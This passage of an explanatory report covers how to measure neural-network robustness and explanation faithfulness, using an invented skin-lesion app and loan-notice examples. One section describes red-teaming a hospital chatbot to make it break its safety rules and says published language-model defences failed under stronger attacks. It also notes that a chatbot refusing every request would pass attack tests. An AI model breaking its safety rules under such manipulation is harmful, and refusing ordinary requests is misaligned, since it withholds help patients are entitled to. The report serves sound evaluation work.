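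Verification tools can also contain mistakes. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Some tools offer less than a full proof. SobolBox, which came twelfth, can report that a property holds after sampling many inputs, and its developer describes such results as high-confidence but unsound. NNV, which came fifth, includes a method with only probabilistic guarantees. Rounding is another problem, because a tool may assume exact arithmetic while the computer running the network rounds its numbers. For 2026 the organisers tightened their checks on counterexamples, because under the old tolerance two tools could give contradictory answers and both be right.

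A KPI on certified accuracy should therefore name the tool, its version, the time limit per case and the kind of guarantee. (ISO/IEC 24029, a series of standards on the robustness of neural networks, also covers formal methods of this kind.)

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing can handle much larger models, because it doesn't analyse what happens inside them. It turns the existing model into a new classifier, which works like this:

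1. Make many copies of the photograph and add different random noise to each.
2. Let the original model classify every copy.
3. Give the most common answer.

If somebody changes the photograph slightly, the noisy copies of the new version still look much like those of the old one, so the vote can shift only by a limited amount. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. The most common answer has at least a share *p* of the votes, and the runner-up therefore has at most 1 − *p*. The winning answer is then safe against every change with an ℓ2 length smaller than this radius:

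radius = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For *p* = 0.9 it is about 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With *σ* = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. At *p* = 0.5 the radius is zero. More noise gives a larger radius for the same *p*, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers *p* and usually ordinary accuracy.

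The guarantee is statistical because *p* is estimated from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, *p* could be somewhat below 0.9, and a tester who wants 99.9% confidence should assume only about 0.87, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.56. With 9,000 votes out of 10,000, the radius would be about 0.61. Each certificate still has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the hospital has to run the model hundreds or thousands of times for each photograph.

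A certified ℓ2 radius of 0.64 is not directly comparable with RobustBench's limit of 8/255, which applies to each value in the image separately. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. With *σ* = 0.5, certifying a radius that large would require *p* above 0.9997.

To calculate certified accuracy, the team counts the photographs that the model classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the promised budget. RobustBench excludes smoothed classifiers from its ranking because they make random choices, although Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can be useful for certificates.

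### A narrow interval and an open one

One model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a small network from 2020 trained to be easy to verify, has both an attack result and a proof. It correctly classifies 44.73% of the unaltered pictures and 32.64% under AutoAttack, and it is proven robust on 32.24%. Its true robust accuracy on this test set therefore lies between 32.24% and 32.64%, with only 40 of the 10,000 pictures undecided.

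The leaderboard's top model has an upper bound of 73.71% on its robust accuracy but no certified lower bound, so the true value could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 73.71%.

The leading network is nevertheless very probably the more robust of the two. Undiscovered attacks would have to lower its score by more than 41 points to put it behind the verified network, and none of the additional tests on the leaderboard has lowered a score by much more than 11. It also classifies 93.68% of ordinary pictures correctly, while the verified network gets more than half of them wrong. Most users would choose the leading network. The verified network's narrow interval is more valuable only to someone who needs a minimum score that no future attack can lower, and only if 32% is high enough to be useful.

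A project that defines the attacker's budget mathematically can report ordinary, robust and certified accuracy together. The skin-lesion team might commit to raising robust accuracy on its 1,000 clinic photographs from 5% in month 1 to 50% in month 36. It would evaluate the model with AutoAttack and a tailored test by outsiders, giving attackers full knowledge of the model and a budget of 2/255. It could also report certified accuracy without setting a target. The team would again have to keep clinic accuracy at 86% or higher, which may prove harder than reaching the robustness target. The 2018 reference model is more than seven points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the ordinarily trained model, and the leading model narrowed that gap using a huge amount of extra data. The team should run a small trial before deciding how much accuracy to give up.

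### Threats without a mathematical boundary

All these figures depend on a precise definition of which changes an attacker may make, and many real threats can't be defined that way. A person can hold a sticker in front of a camera or photograph a lesion at an odd angle. An attacker can write anything to a language model, and no formula separates harmless rewordings from hostile ones. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that published defences for language models did far worse under stronger tests than in their developers' own tests, where many had failure rates near zero.

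Without a boundary, a team cannot calculate certified accuracy for the whole threat, but it can report what happened in a stated test. A KPI for a hospital chatbot could be that testers make it break its safety rules in no more than three of 50 agreed scenarios in month 36, compared with 20 in month 1. The test would use four outside testers with a full description of the defences and 80 hours between them. The result would apply only to these testers, this much effort and these scenarios. No number of failed attacks could establish that the chatbot is secure against manipulation.

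Robustness is better measured per scenario than per attempt, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A patient attacker could therefore usually defeat a system that fails on only 1% of attempts.

The same caution applies when every attack fails. If 300 randomly chosen attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attempts of this kind would succeed. But attackers don't choose at random. They learn from failed attempts and may use a method that was not in the sample, so they could succeed more than 1% of the time.

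A fixed set of attacks is useful for checking that an update has not reopened an old weakness. It becomes a poor measure of progress once developers have adjusted the system to it, so the team needs new testers, who are free to change their approach, for each reported result. This matters particularly for projects such as TRUMAN, whose researchers design both the attacks and the protections. The KPI also needs a measure of usefulness, such as the share of ordinary patients' questions that the chatbot answers properly, because a chatbot that refuses every request would pass any attack test.

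## Whether an explanation is faithful to the model

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that an explanation can have either quality without the other. Their example is a program trained on human-written justifications to justify another model's decisions. Its justifications will sound sensible, but nothing in its training ties them to what the other model did. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

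Heat maps can mislead in the same way. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared maps from several popular methods with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture. The edge detector has no access to the model, yet its outlines closely resembled some of the maps. In the invented skin-lesion project, it would trace the border of the lesion. Dermatologists look at the border too, so they might well approve of such a map even if the model had relied on the ruler next to the lesion.

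Researchers have no known correct heat map to compare an explanation against, so they alter the input or the model and check whether the model's response is consistent with the explanation. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results vary between tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem for this reason.

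### Three measures

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output, as a heat map does for the areas of a photograph. A rationale only selects some parts, such as the three words in a letter that supposedly determined the output. A team can turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping the parts with the highest scores.

In the formulas below, *s*(*x*) is the score that the model gives its answer for the input *x*, for example a probability of 0.92 for "malignant". The tester keeps measuring the score for "malignant" even if the model would give a different answer for the altered photograph.

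Two of the measures come from *ERASER* (DeYoung and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of language tasks in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. For a rationale *R* they are:

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(only *R* kept)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* removed)

Higher scores are better for comprehensiveness but, despite the name, worse for sufficiency. A low sufficiency score means that the rationale alone supports the answer almost as well as the whole input does.

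Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (Yeh and colleagues, 2019), tests the numbers in an attribution. The tester changes the input in many ways and compares the predicted change in the score with the observed one:

infidelity = average of (*φ* · *I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²

Here *φ* is the list of attribution scores and *I* is the change to the input. If the tester only removes features that are either present or absent, *φ* · *I* is the sum of the removed features' attribution scores. A lower value of the measure is better, and zero means every prediction was exact.

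A model might give "malignant" a score of 1 if a lesion has an irregular border or uneven colour, and 0 if it has neither. Suppose a lesion has both, but the explanation includes only the border. With only the border left, the score is still 1, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible value. With the border removed, the uneven colour keeps the score at 1, so comprehensiveness is also 1 − 1 = 0, the worst possible value. Both results describe the model correctly, because the border is enough to produce a score of 1 but isn't necessary.

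Infidelity depends on which removals the tester tries. If the tester removes one feature at a time, the score never changes, and the best attribution gives both features a zero, as if the model used neither. If the tester also removes both together, equally often, the best attribution gives each feature one third:

[(⅓ − 0)² + (⅓ − 0)² + (⅔ − 1)²] ÷ 3 = 1/9

No pair of numbers gets this down to zero, because the effect of one feature depends on whether the other is there.

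A rationale that names both features gets the best possible result on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. For any model, a rationale that contains the entire input does too, even though it explains nothing. The two measures are therefore useful only for comparing rationales of the same length.

### Three explanations and three winners

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use a single example to prove that any two of these measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. A model gives its answer a score of 20 when all four input features are present. Removing the first feature alone lowers the score by 12, the second by 3, the third by 2 and the fourth by 1. The example compares three attributions for this answer, and each attribution's two highest-scoring features form its rationale.

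| Attribution scores for features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on one measure. The attribution 12, 3, 2, 1 exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it ranks last on the other two measures. Feature 1 matters a lot when the other three are present, but features 1 and 2 alone reach a score of only 1. The model isn't especially unusual, since adding a feature never lowers its score. The proof does not show how often such reversals in ranking happen in practice.

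Shanklin and colleagues think the measures conflict because the word "faithful" leaves several choices open. They describe each measure by three components:

- the comparisons, meaning the altered inputs that the tester gives to the model
- the assessment, meaning the response that counts in the explanation's favour
- the aggregation, meaning the way the tester combines the results into one number

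They rewrite eight measures in this form. For comprehensiveness, the tester removes the rationale, makes one comparison, and counts a fall in the score as favourable. For AOPC (area over the perturbation curve), a fall is also favourable, but the tester averages over many comparisons, removing the top feature, then the top two, and so on. For sufficiency, the tester removes everything except the rationale and counts a stable score as favourable. A rationale can be read as a claim that the model needed these features or that they were enough for it, so the tester has to decide which claim to check.

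### Reasons for refusing a loan

US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The official interpretation requires that these reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues use this requirement to examine how far an explanation's purpose can settle the open choices.

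A procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant and divides the difference in risk score among factors such as credit history. To calculate each factor's share, it switches the factors one at a time from the reference applicant's values to the applicant's, and averages the factor's effect on the score over all possible orders. The applicant's notice names the factors with the largest shares.

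The bank's researchers illustrate this with a reference applicant who has a favourable value on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference applicant who barely qualifies, because the notice should show rejected applicants where they fell short. One of the official examples also compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score.

Factors that act together are harder to deal with. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 points evenly between the two combined factors, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. If the figure for credit use were wrong, correcting it alone would remove all 4 points, but the notice would give the applicant no reason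 to check it.

The bank could instead rank factors by what happens when each one changes alone. This fails when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, because correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the method attributes the penalty to neither. The skin-lesion model with the border and the colour has the same structure. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open. The law and its stated purposes gave them good grounds for one choice and competing grounds for another, and most research projects have much less guidance than a statute provides.

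### How well the metrics agree in practice

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested 13 explanation methods with 17 metrics, some of which measure properties other than faithfulness. They used eight datasets and four models that sort documents, label their entries or answer questions about them. They then compared how the metrics ranked the methods.

Five faithfulness metrics, including sufficiency and AOPC, correlated strongly with one another. A sixth, Sensitivity-N, had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with other faithfulness metrics. Infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none of the others. Most explanations failed monotonicity, a yes-or-no test, because even a tiny fluctuation in the scores counts as failure. The version of infidelity that adds random noise to the input gave nearly the same value to 11 of the 13 methods. Saifullah and colleagues consider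 both metrics unreliable for these models.

The agreement among the other metrics is encouraging, but the researchers calculated all of them by replacing parts of the documents with the same values, so a bad choice of values could distort all the results in the same direction. Occlusion, which Saifullah and colleagues rate best overall, covers parts of the input and records how the model's score changes. The metrics measure nearly the same thing, so occlusion's high rating is probably due partly to this similarity.

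The three best methods also gave conflicting results about what the model had used. On one collection of documents, one method attributed up to 80% of the most important features to the page image, while another put most of the weight on the text. A project could cite good scores for either method, but its users would get different explanations depending on which one it picked.

An earlier study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019), was more pessimistic. It checked the metrics' reliability as if they were psychological tests, using one image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, four heat-map methods, and an edge detector for comparison.

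For each metric, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. Alpha is 1 if the metric ranks the methods in the same order on every photograph and 0 if the order is random. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable, and the highest they found was 0.48.

The ranking of the methods also depended on details of the calculation. When the researchers removed the most important pixels first, one method ranked highest if they replaced the pixels with the average colour, and another if they used random colours. When they removed the least important pixels first, the ranking reversed, and the edge detector was among the best. Tomsett and colleagues stress that results from a single model show that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

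The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because Tomsett and colleagues' alpha concerns single photographs, whereas Saifullah and colleagues ranked methods by their averages over whole datasets. A metric can be steady on average and still be unreliable for a single photograph. So the hospitals could use a faithfulness metric to compare two heat-map methods over 1,000 photographs, but they shouldn't show doctors a faithfulness score next to each map.

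### What a falling score proves

Most of these metrics depend on a simple argument. Removing the features that the explanation calls important lowers the score, so the explanation is faithful. Written out in full, it needs three premises:

1. The score fell because the model lost the information in those features.
2. It fell by more than it would have if the tester had removed other features that an uninformed guess might have picked.
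3. The explanation claims that the model depended on those features, and nothing more.

An applicant may read the "principal reasons" in the credit notices as advice on what to correct, so the claim in premise 3 needs checking.

Premise 2 calls for a good control. Suppose the tenth of a photograph marked by the heat map causes a larger fall than a random tenth in 80% of cases. Lesions are usually near the middle of the picture, so a fixed patch in the middle, chosen without any information about the model, might beat a random tenth in 76% of cases. Most of the heat map's success would then come from how photographers frame lesions.

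Premise 1 is the most doubtful of the three, because a blank patch makes the picture unusual, and this alone may lower the score. To limit this effect, Saifullah and colleagues tested several replacements in random places and chose the one that reduced the model's performance least. They reasoned that all replacements remove information, so any extra drop in performance is more likely to come from the unusual input. But a replacement can also remove too little information. Tomsett and colleagues note that painting an edge in the average colour leaves the edge visible and only changes its contrast.

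An unchanged score doesn't show that the explanation is wrong either. The explanation may still name a feature that the model used, as with the border, for which the colour was a backup.

### Retraining the model

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is meant to solve the problem of unnatural inputs. Hooker and colleagues introduced it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The tester removes the top-ranked pixels from all the pictures, trains a new model on the altered pictures and measures its accuracy. Because the new model has been trained on pictures with gaps, such pictures are no longer unusual inputs for it. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels contained useful information.

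*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, a 2021 paper, applied ROAR to CIFAR-10. For three well-known methods, accuracy did not drop until the researchers had removed 70% of the pixels. The retrained model may have learned to use pixels that the original one had ignored, so the methods did not necessarily mark the wrong pixels. If the hospitals removed every lesion's border, a retrained model could switch to colour without losing accuracy. Hooker and colleagues themselves note that with fully redundant features, accuracy might not fall until all of them are gone. ROAR therefore gives better evidence about what information the pictures contain than about how a particular model used it.

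ROAR is also biased toward blurry maps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). The 2021 experiment fits this finding, because smoothing alone improved one method's results to match those of the leading methods, even though smoothing a map adds no information about the model.

The computation ROAR requires is another obstacle. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal, with three training runs for each combination, for a total of 120 models. This was too many to train on ImageNet, so the paper used the much smaller CIFAR-10. ROAR also scores only a method as a whole, not individual maps.

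### Scrambling the model

Adebayo and colleagues test explanations by changing the model instead of the input. In one check, they replace the numbers the model has learned with random ones, layer by layer. In another, they train a model on pictures with shuffled labels, so it can memorise the training pictures but does no better than guessing on new ones. An explanation that depends on what a model has learned should look very different in both checks.

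The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the checks. The Integrated Gradients map still showed a recognisable outline of a bird after the researchers had scrambled several layers, but its positive and negative values no longer matched the original, a change that someone judging the maps by eye would probably have missed.

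*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the check depends on the pictures used. Guided Backpropagation passed on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the correct answer, because its maps highlighted that object and looked different for an untrained model. When a picture contains only one object, the maps of a trained and an untrained model may look alike because there is little else to highlight.

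The checks are cheap, so a team should run them on its own images before spending money on anything else. A method that fails them is a poor way to find out what the model learned, but passing proves much less. A program that turned the model's internal numbers into an arbitrary pattern of dots would also pass, because the dots would change whenever the numbers did.

### Models with a known reason

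The pictures with several objects also nearly provide an answer key, because an accurate model must have used the deciding object. The hospitals could do something similar by adding a small blue or green dot at a random place in each training photograph, choosing its colour regardless of the diagnosis, and training a copy of the classifier to report the colour. If the copy is accurate on new photographs, it must be using the dot, and the team can count how often the heat map marks it.

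A good result would not prove that the maps are faithful for the real classifier, because a dot is small and has a clear position, while a diagnosis may depend on texture spread over the whole lesion. Tomsett and colleagues tried to generate pictures with known correct maps, but succeeded only with very simple models, whose results did not resemble those from more complex ones. Yeh and colleagues found that infidelity agreed with human evaluation in a setting with known true explanations, but in DocXEval another team found it useless.

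A team can also test the metric with explanations it knows are bad. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) did this for written explanations by withholding most of the relevant input from the program that wrote them. A good metric should give these explanations worse scores. For heat maps, the team could swap the maps between patients and recalculate the metric. If the score hardly changes, the metric is not measuring anything specific to the photograph.

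### Whether to use such metrics at all

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover concluded in a 2025 study, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, that some of these metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Shanklin and colleagues think a developer can justify choosing one metric over another by the purpose of the explanation.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness give different results for the border and the colour because they measure different things, so the difference doesn't show that either is unreliable. If a doctor uses the heat map to check that the model didn't rely on the ruler, the team should test comprehensiveness by removing the marked area and seeing whether the model's answer changes. If the hospital wants to send only the marked area to a specialist, the team should test sufficiency by seeing whether the model gives the same answer from that area alone,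 and should also ask the specialist whether it is enough.

A metric that gives almost every method the same value, or whose top-ranked method depends on the colour of the replacement pixels, is imprecise whatever purpose it is chosen for. A developer who chooses the metric after seeing the results can also always find a purpose that justifies the choice. It seems reasonable to use these metrics to compare versions of an explanation within one project, under fixed conditions and with controls, but they are not good enough to certify that a system's explanations are faithful. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, also advise against making faithfulness the only criterion, partly because of Tomsett and colleagues' results.

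### What a faithfulness KPI has to fix in advance

The skin-lesion team's original KPI compared the marked tenth of each photograph with a random tenth. The table shows a stricter version.

| Part | What the KPI states |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model's answer depends more on the marked area than on the most prominent outlines in the photograph |
| Explanation | Heat maps from one named method, with its software version and settings |
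| Score | The model's probability for its original answer, which the team keeps following after altering the photograph |
| Size | The tenth of the photograph with the highest attribution scores |
| Removal | Strong blur of a stated width |
| Control | The tenth that an edge detector marks, smoothed to be as coarse as the heat map |
| Aggregation | The share of the 1,000 phone photographs in which blurring the marked tenth causes the larger fall |
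| Checks | The maps change when the team scrambles the model, and the result drops clearly when it swaps the maps between patients |
| Second measurement | The same test with the average colour instead of blur, reported without a target |

Blurring removes detail but keeps the general layout of the picture, which is why Schiller and colleagues use it in a similar test of explanations of a model's uncertainty. Comparing two blurred areas of the same photograph also helps if the classifier becomes less sensitive to blur during the project. The score would then fall less for both areas, whereas the average fall alone would make the heat maps look less faithful than before.

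The team cannot keep the 60% baseline and 80% target because they came from the comparison with a random tenth. It should settle the width of the blur and the other details on separate photographs, then measure a new baseline in month 1 before setting the target. The KPI also needs the earlier safeguard on clinic accuracy, because a team could make a model easier to explain by making it worse. If the heat maps improve under blur but get worse with the average colour, the team should publish both results and not claim that the maps have become more faithful.

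## Stability, brevity and the toolkits that score explanations

A faithful heat map can still be a poor one. It may look quite different when the patient takes a second photograph, or mark so many places that a doctor cannot tell which ones mattered. Researchers have metrics for such properties too, and a computer can calculate them without any users. The trouble is that a useless explanation can get a top score on any of them, as the table shows for the invented skin-lesion project. (A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different answer, such as "we would have approved the loan if your income had been €10,000 higher".)

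| Property | Useless explanation with a top score | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stability: similar inputs get similar explanations | The same heat map for every photograph | Compare the maps for "malignant" and "benign", which should differ |
| Brevity: the explanation is small | One pixel, picked at random | Cover the pixel and see whether the model's score changes |
| Agreement with a region that a person has marked | The outline drawn by a program that finds lesions but has no access to the classifier | Scramble the classifier and see whether the map changes |
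| Validity and closeness of a counterfactual | An invisible change to the pixels that fools the classifier | Compare the altered photograph with real photographs of benign lesions |

### How to measure stability

A common measure is the local Lipschitz estimate, which David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed in 2018. The tester makes small changes to an input *x* and records how much the explanation *e* changes in proportion:

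*L*(*x*) = largest value of ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x′*)‖ ÷ ‖*x* − *x′*‖ among the nearby inputs *x′* that the tester tried

The double bars stand for the ℓ2 length of a difference, as in the attack budgets. Suppose an explanation gives two features the scores 0.6 and 0.4. A change of length 0.1 in the input turns these into 0.5 and 0.5, a difference of 0.14, so the ratio is 1.4. Another change of the same length turns the original scores into 0.3 and 0.7, and the ratio is 4.2. If the tester tries only these two changes, *L* is the larger ratio, 4.2. Lower is better, and an explanation that never changes gets the best possible score, 0.

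Trying more nearby inputs can only raise *L*, so a project has to keep their number and distance fixed. It also has to put all heat maps on the same scale, because dividing every attribution score by ten would make *L* ten times smaller without changing how the picture looks.

Some explanation methods rely on random samples and can produce different maps for the same photograph. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) treats consistency between such maps as a separate property. Schiller and colleagues test it by repeating the calculation with different random seeds. The hospitals should run this test first, because otherwise they may attribute differences to a new photograph when the method itself caused them.

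### When an explanation ought to change

Many researchers call stability "robustness", which can be confused with the robustness of the model. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the word "continuity" to avoid this. If the app showed the same heat map every time, its explanations would be perfectly stable even if the slightest blur changed its diagnosis.

An explanation can also be unstable because it correctly follows a change in which feature determines the model's score. Suppose a classifier's malignancy score is the larger of two numbers, one for an irregular border and one for uneven colour. A lesion has 0.501 for border and 0.500 for colour, so the border determines the score. In slightly different light, the colour value rises to 0.502 and determines the score instead, although the score has risen by only 0.001. An attribution that gives 1 to the deciding feature and 0 to the other changes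 from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The local Lipschitz estimate is then about 707, which indicates a very unstable explanation.

Attributing one half to each feature would be perfectly stable here. A doctor might even prefer this, since both features came close to deciding the outcome, but it would hide the switch.

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, advise testers to check that the model's output has stayed the same before comparing explanations, because an attack that changes the prediction should also change the explanation. The check is sensible, but it would not have caught the switch from border to colour, because the output hardly changed.

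For a stability KPI, the hospitals could photograph 500 lesions twice, a few seconds apart. If the app changed its diagnosis in 60 of the pairs, the team would measure how much the marked tenths of the two photographs overlap in the other 440. It should also publish the 60, because a more fragile model would have more of the difficult pairs excluded, which might make its remaining maps look more stable. The team also needs a control, such as the overlap between maps of different patients. If that is nearly as high, the maps are stable mainly because they all look alike.

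### Brevity and marked regions

The simplest measure of brevity is the number of features in the explanation. For heat maps, researchers often use entropy, which is low when a few pixels have most of the attribution:

complexity = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

*pᵢ* is pixel *i*'s share of the total attribution, ignoring signs. A map with everything on one pixel scores 0. A solid square of 400 equally important pixels scores ln 400, about 6.0, while 50 equally important pixels scattered over the whole photograph score about 3.9. The scattered pixels therefore count as simpler, though most people would find the square easier to take in.

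Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, ran into this problem with all three of their complexity metrics, which treat pixels separately and ignore their positions. On images, these metrics ranked layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) first among 17 methods. LRP tends to pick out very few pixels, and it ranked between 11th and 16th on ten of the study's 11 faithfulness metrics. Klein and colleagues recommend developing new complexity metrics or returning to careful user studies.

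Localisation measures how well a heat map agrees with a region that a person has outlined as the important part of a picture. One common score is intersection over union, which divides the area where the outlined region and the heat map's highlighted region overlap by the total area they cover together. If each region covers 2,000 pixels and they share 1,000, the score is 1,000 ÷ 3,000, or 0.33. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a trivial map that always highlights the centre can score well.

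A low score is just as hard to interpret, because if the classifier relied on the ruler, a truthful map would score zero. Localisation therefore measures plausibility, unless the team knows which region the model must have used, as with the coloured dots. It is still a popular approach. Dembinsky and colleagues found 119 publications that compare explanations with a supposedly correct one, taken from people or from specially constructed data, which is more than they found for any other kind of metric.

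### Counterfactuals

Two measures are standard for counterfactual explanations. Validity is the share of proposed changes that make the model give the other answer. Closeness is the size of the change, for example the number of facts about a loan applicant that would have to change.

Closeness and validity are each easy to satisfy alone. A program that returns the original photograph has perfect closeness but zero validity. Validity is perfect, but closeness poor, if the program always returns the same photograph of another patient's harmless mole. Adversarial attacks do well on both because they search for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. But a doctor shown two photographs that look identical and get different diagnoses would learn only that the model is fragile.

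Nauta and colleagues describe two further measures for counterfactuals. Connectedness is high if a continuous path links the counterfactual to a real example in the training data, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of the model. Pragmatism measures how difficult the change would be for the person to make. No applicant can act on "if you were ten years younger", even if that counterfactual is valid and close to the original input.

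Comparing average closeness can also mislead. Suppose one method finds a valid change for 95% of rejected applicants, altering three facts on average, and another finds one for only 40%, altering 1.5 on average. The second method may have succeeded only with applicants who had nearly qualified. A fair comparison includes only the applicants for whom both methods found a valid change.

Many methods construct counterfactuals by searching directly for close and plausible ones. Dembinsky and colleagues see a risk of circularity, citing Goodhart's law that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise for it. A project that uses such a method should report a measure that the search did not use.

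### Twelve properties and 41 groups of metrics

The best-known catalogue of explanation qualities is the "Co-12" properties by Nauta and colleagues. The first six concern the content of an explanation, the next three its presentation and the last three its user.

| Property | Question about the skin-lesion app's explanation |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Is it faithful to the classifier? |
| Completeness | How much of the classifier's behaviour does it cover? |
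| Consistency | Does the same photograph always get the same explanation? |
| Continuity | Do similar photographs get similar explanations? |
| Contrastivity | Does it make clear why the answer was "malignant" and not "benign"? |
| Covariate complexity | Does it use concepts that people understand, such as "irregular border"? |
| Compactness | Is it short enough? |
| Composition | Are the format and layout clear? |
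| Confidence | Does it include a measure of certainty? |
| Context | Does it suit the needs and expertise of the person reading it? |
| Coherence | Does it agree with what dermatologists already know? |
| Controllability | Can the doctor correct it or interact with it? |

Nauta and colleagues used the list to review papers from 12 leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked reasonable. About 58% included quantitative evaluation and 22% a user study. Only 23% of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the field concerned. Most of the papers that measured anything covered just one or two of the 12 properties. Quantitative evaluation became slightly more common over those years, but the share of papers with user studies stayed at around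 20%.

The VXAI review by Dembinsky and colleagues is newer and covers only metrics that don't require users. It sorts metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. Eighteen groups measure faithfulness directly, while one measures efficiency, mostly through computing time. Having more groups doesn't mean researchers can measure a property better, since one good metric may be more useful than several weak ones.

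For anyone writing a KPI, the review's most important finding is that few metrics have clear thresholds or benchmarks for a good explanation. A team that measures a local Lipschitz estimate of 4.2 cannot look up whether this is acceptable. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing the explanation with naive or random ones, which at least shows whether it scores better than they do. The hospitals could use a constant map, a random map and an edge detector as baselines.

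The metrics are also unevenly spread across types of explanation. Of the 41 groups, 25 cover feature attributions, such as heat maps. Dembinsky and colleagues found published support for using 15 groups with example-based explanations (which include counterfactuals), 11 with simple models that imitate the original one, six with explanations in terms of human concepts, and only two with written explanations. They think 17 groups could work for written explanations, but nobody has validated most of these adaptations. A project whose chatbot gives written explanations will therefore find few validated metrics in this catalogue.

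### Toolkits and benchmarks

Quantus is a software toolkit that lets a team run explanation metrics on its own model and data. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists six categories of Quantus metrics: faithfulness, robustness (meaning stability), localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic metrics. Randomisation covers checks such as scrambling the model, and axiomatic metrics test whether an explanation obeys stated mathematical rules. The toolkit had 27 metrics in 2023 and now has more than 30, and researchers are still adding others, such as the QGE measure from *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025). Schiller and colleagues cite a comparison in which Quantus covered six of the twelve Co-12 properties, more than any other toolkit. Several of the remaining six depend on users.

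OpenXAI, which Chirag Agarwal and colleagues published in 2022, is narrower. It provides metrics, datasets and trained models, mainly for tabular data such as credit records, so that different teams can test explanation methods under the same conditions. Its original 11 metrics mainly measure the faithfulness and stability of feature attributions.

LATEC, a benchmark by Klein and colleagues, compares 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics on images, three-dimensional scans, and point clouds (sets of points that trace an object's shape). It uses three datasets and three model designs for each type of data, giving 7,560 combinations in all. They have published the roughly 327,000 heat maps and 378,000 scores, so others can test a new metric without recalculating everything.

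Newer work has mostly extended such comparisons to other material, as DocXEval did for document models in 2026. That year, Schiller and colleagues adapted Co-12 to explanations of why a model is uncertain, and tried eight metrics on wine data and handwritten digits. They implemented only four of the 12 properties, because the others depended on users or the application, or were conceptually difficult. They also added a property they call conveyance, which measures whether an explanation reflects an increase in uncertainty that the testers deliberately caused.

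### Whether the rankings hold

LATEC's rankings depend heavily on the metric. On images, Integrated Gradients ranked first of 17 methods on the local Lipschitz estimate and one other stability metric, but between 11th and 13th on the other four. Occlusion, which did best overall in DocXEval, ranked from second to 16th on the faithfulness metrics. For occlusion and three other methods, the metrics agreed significantly better than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases.

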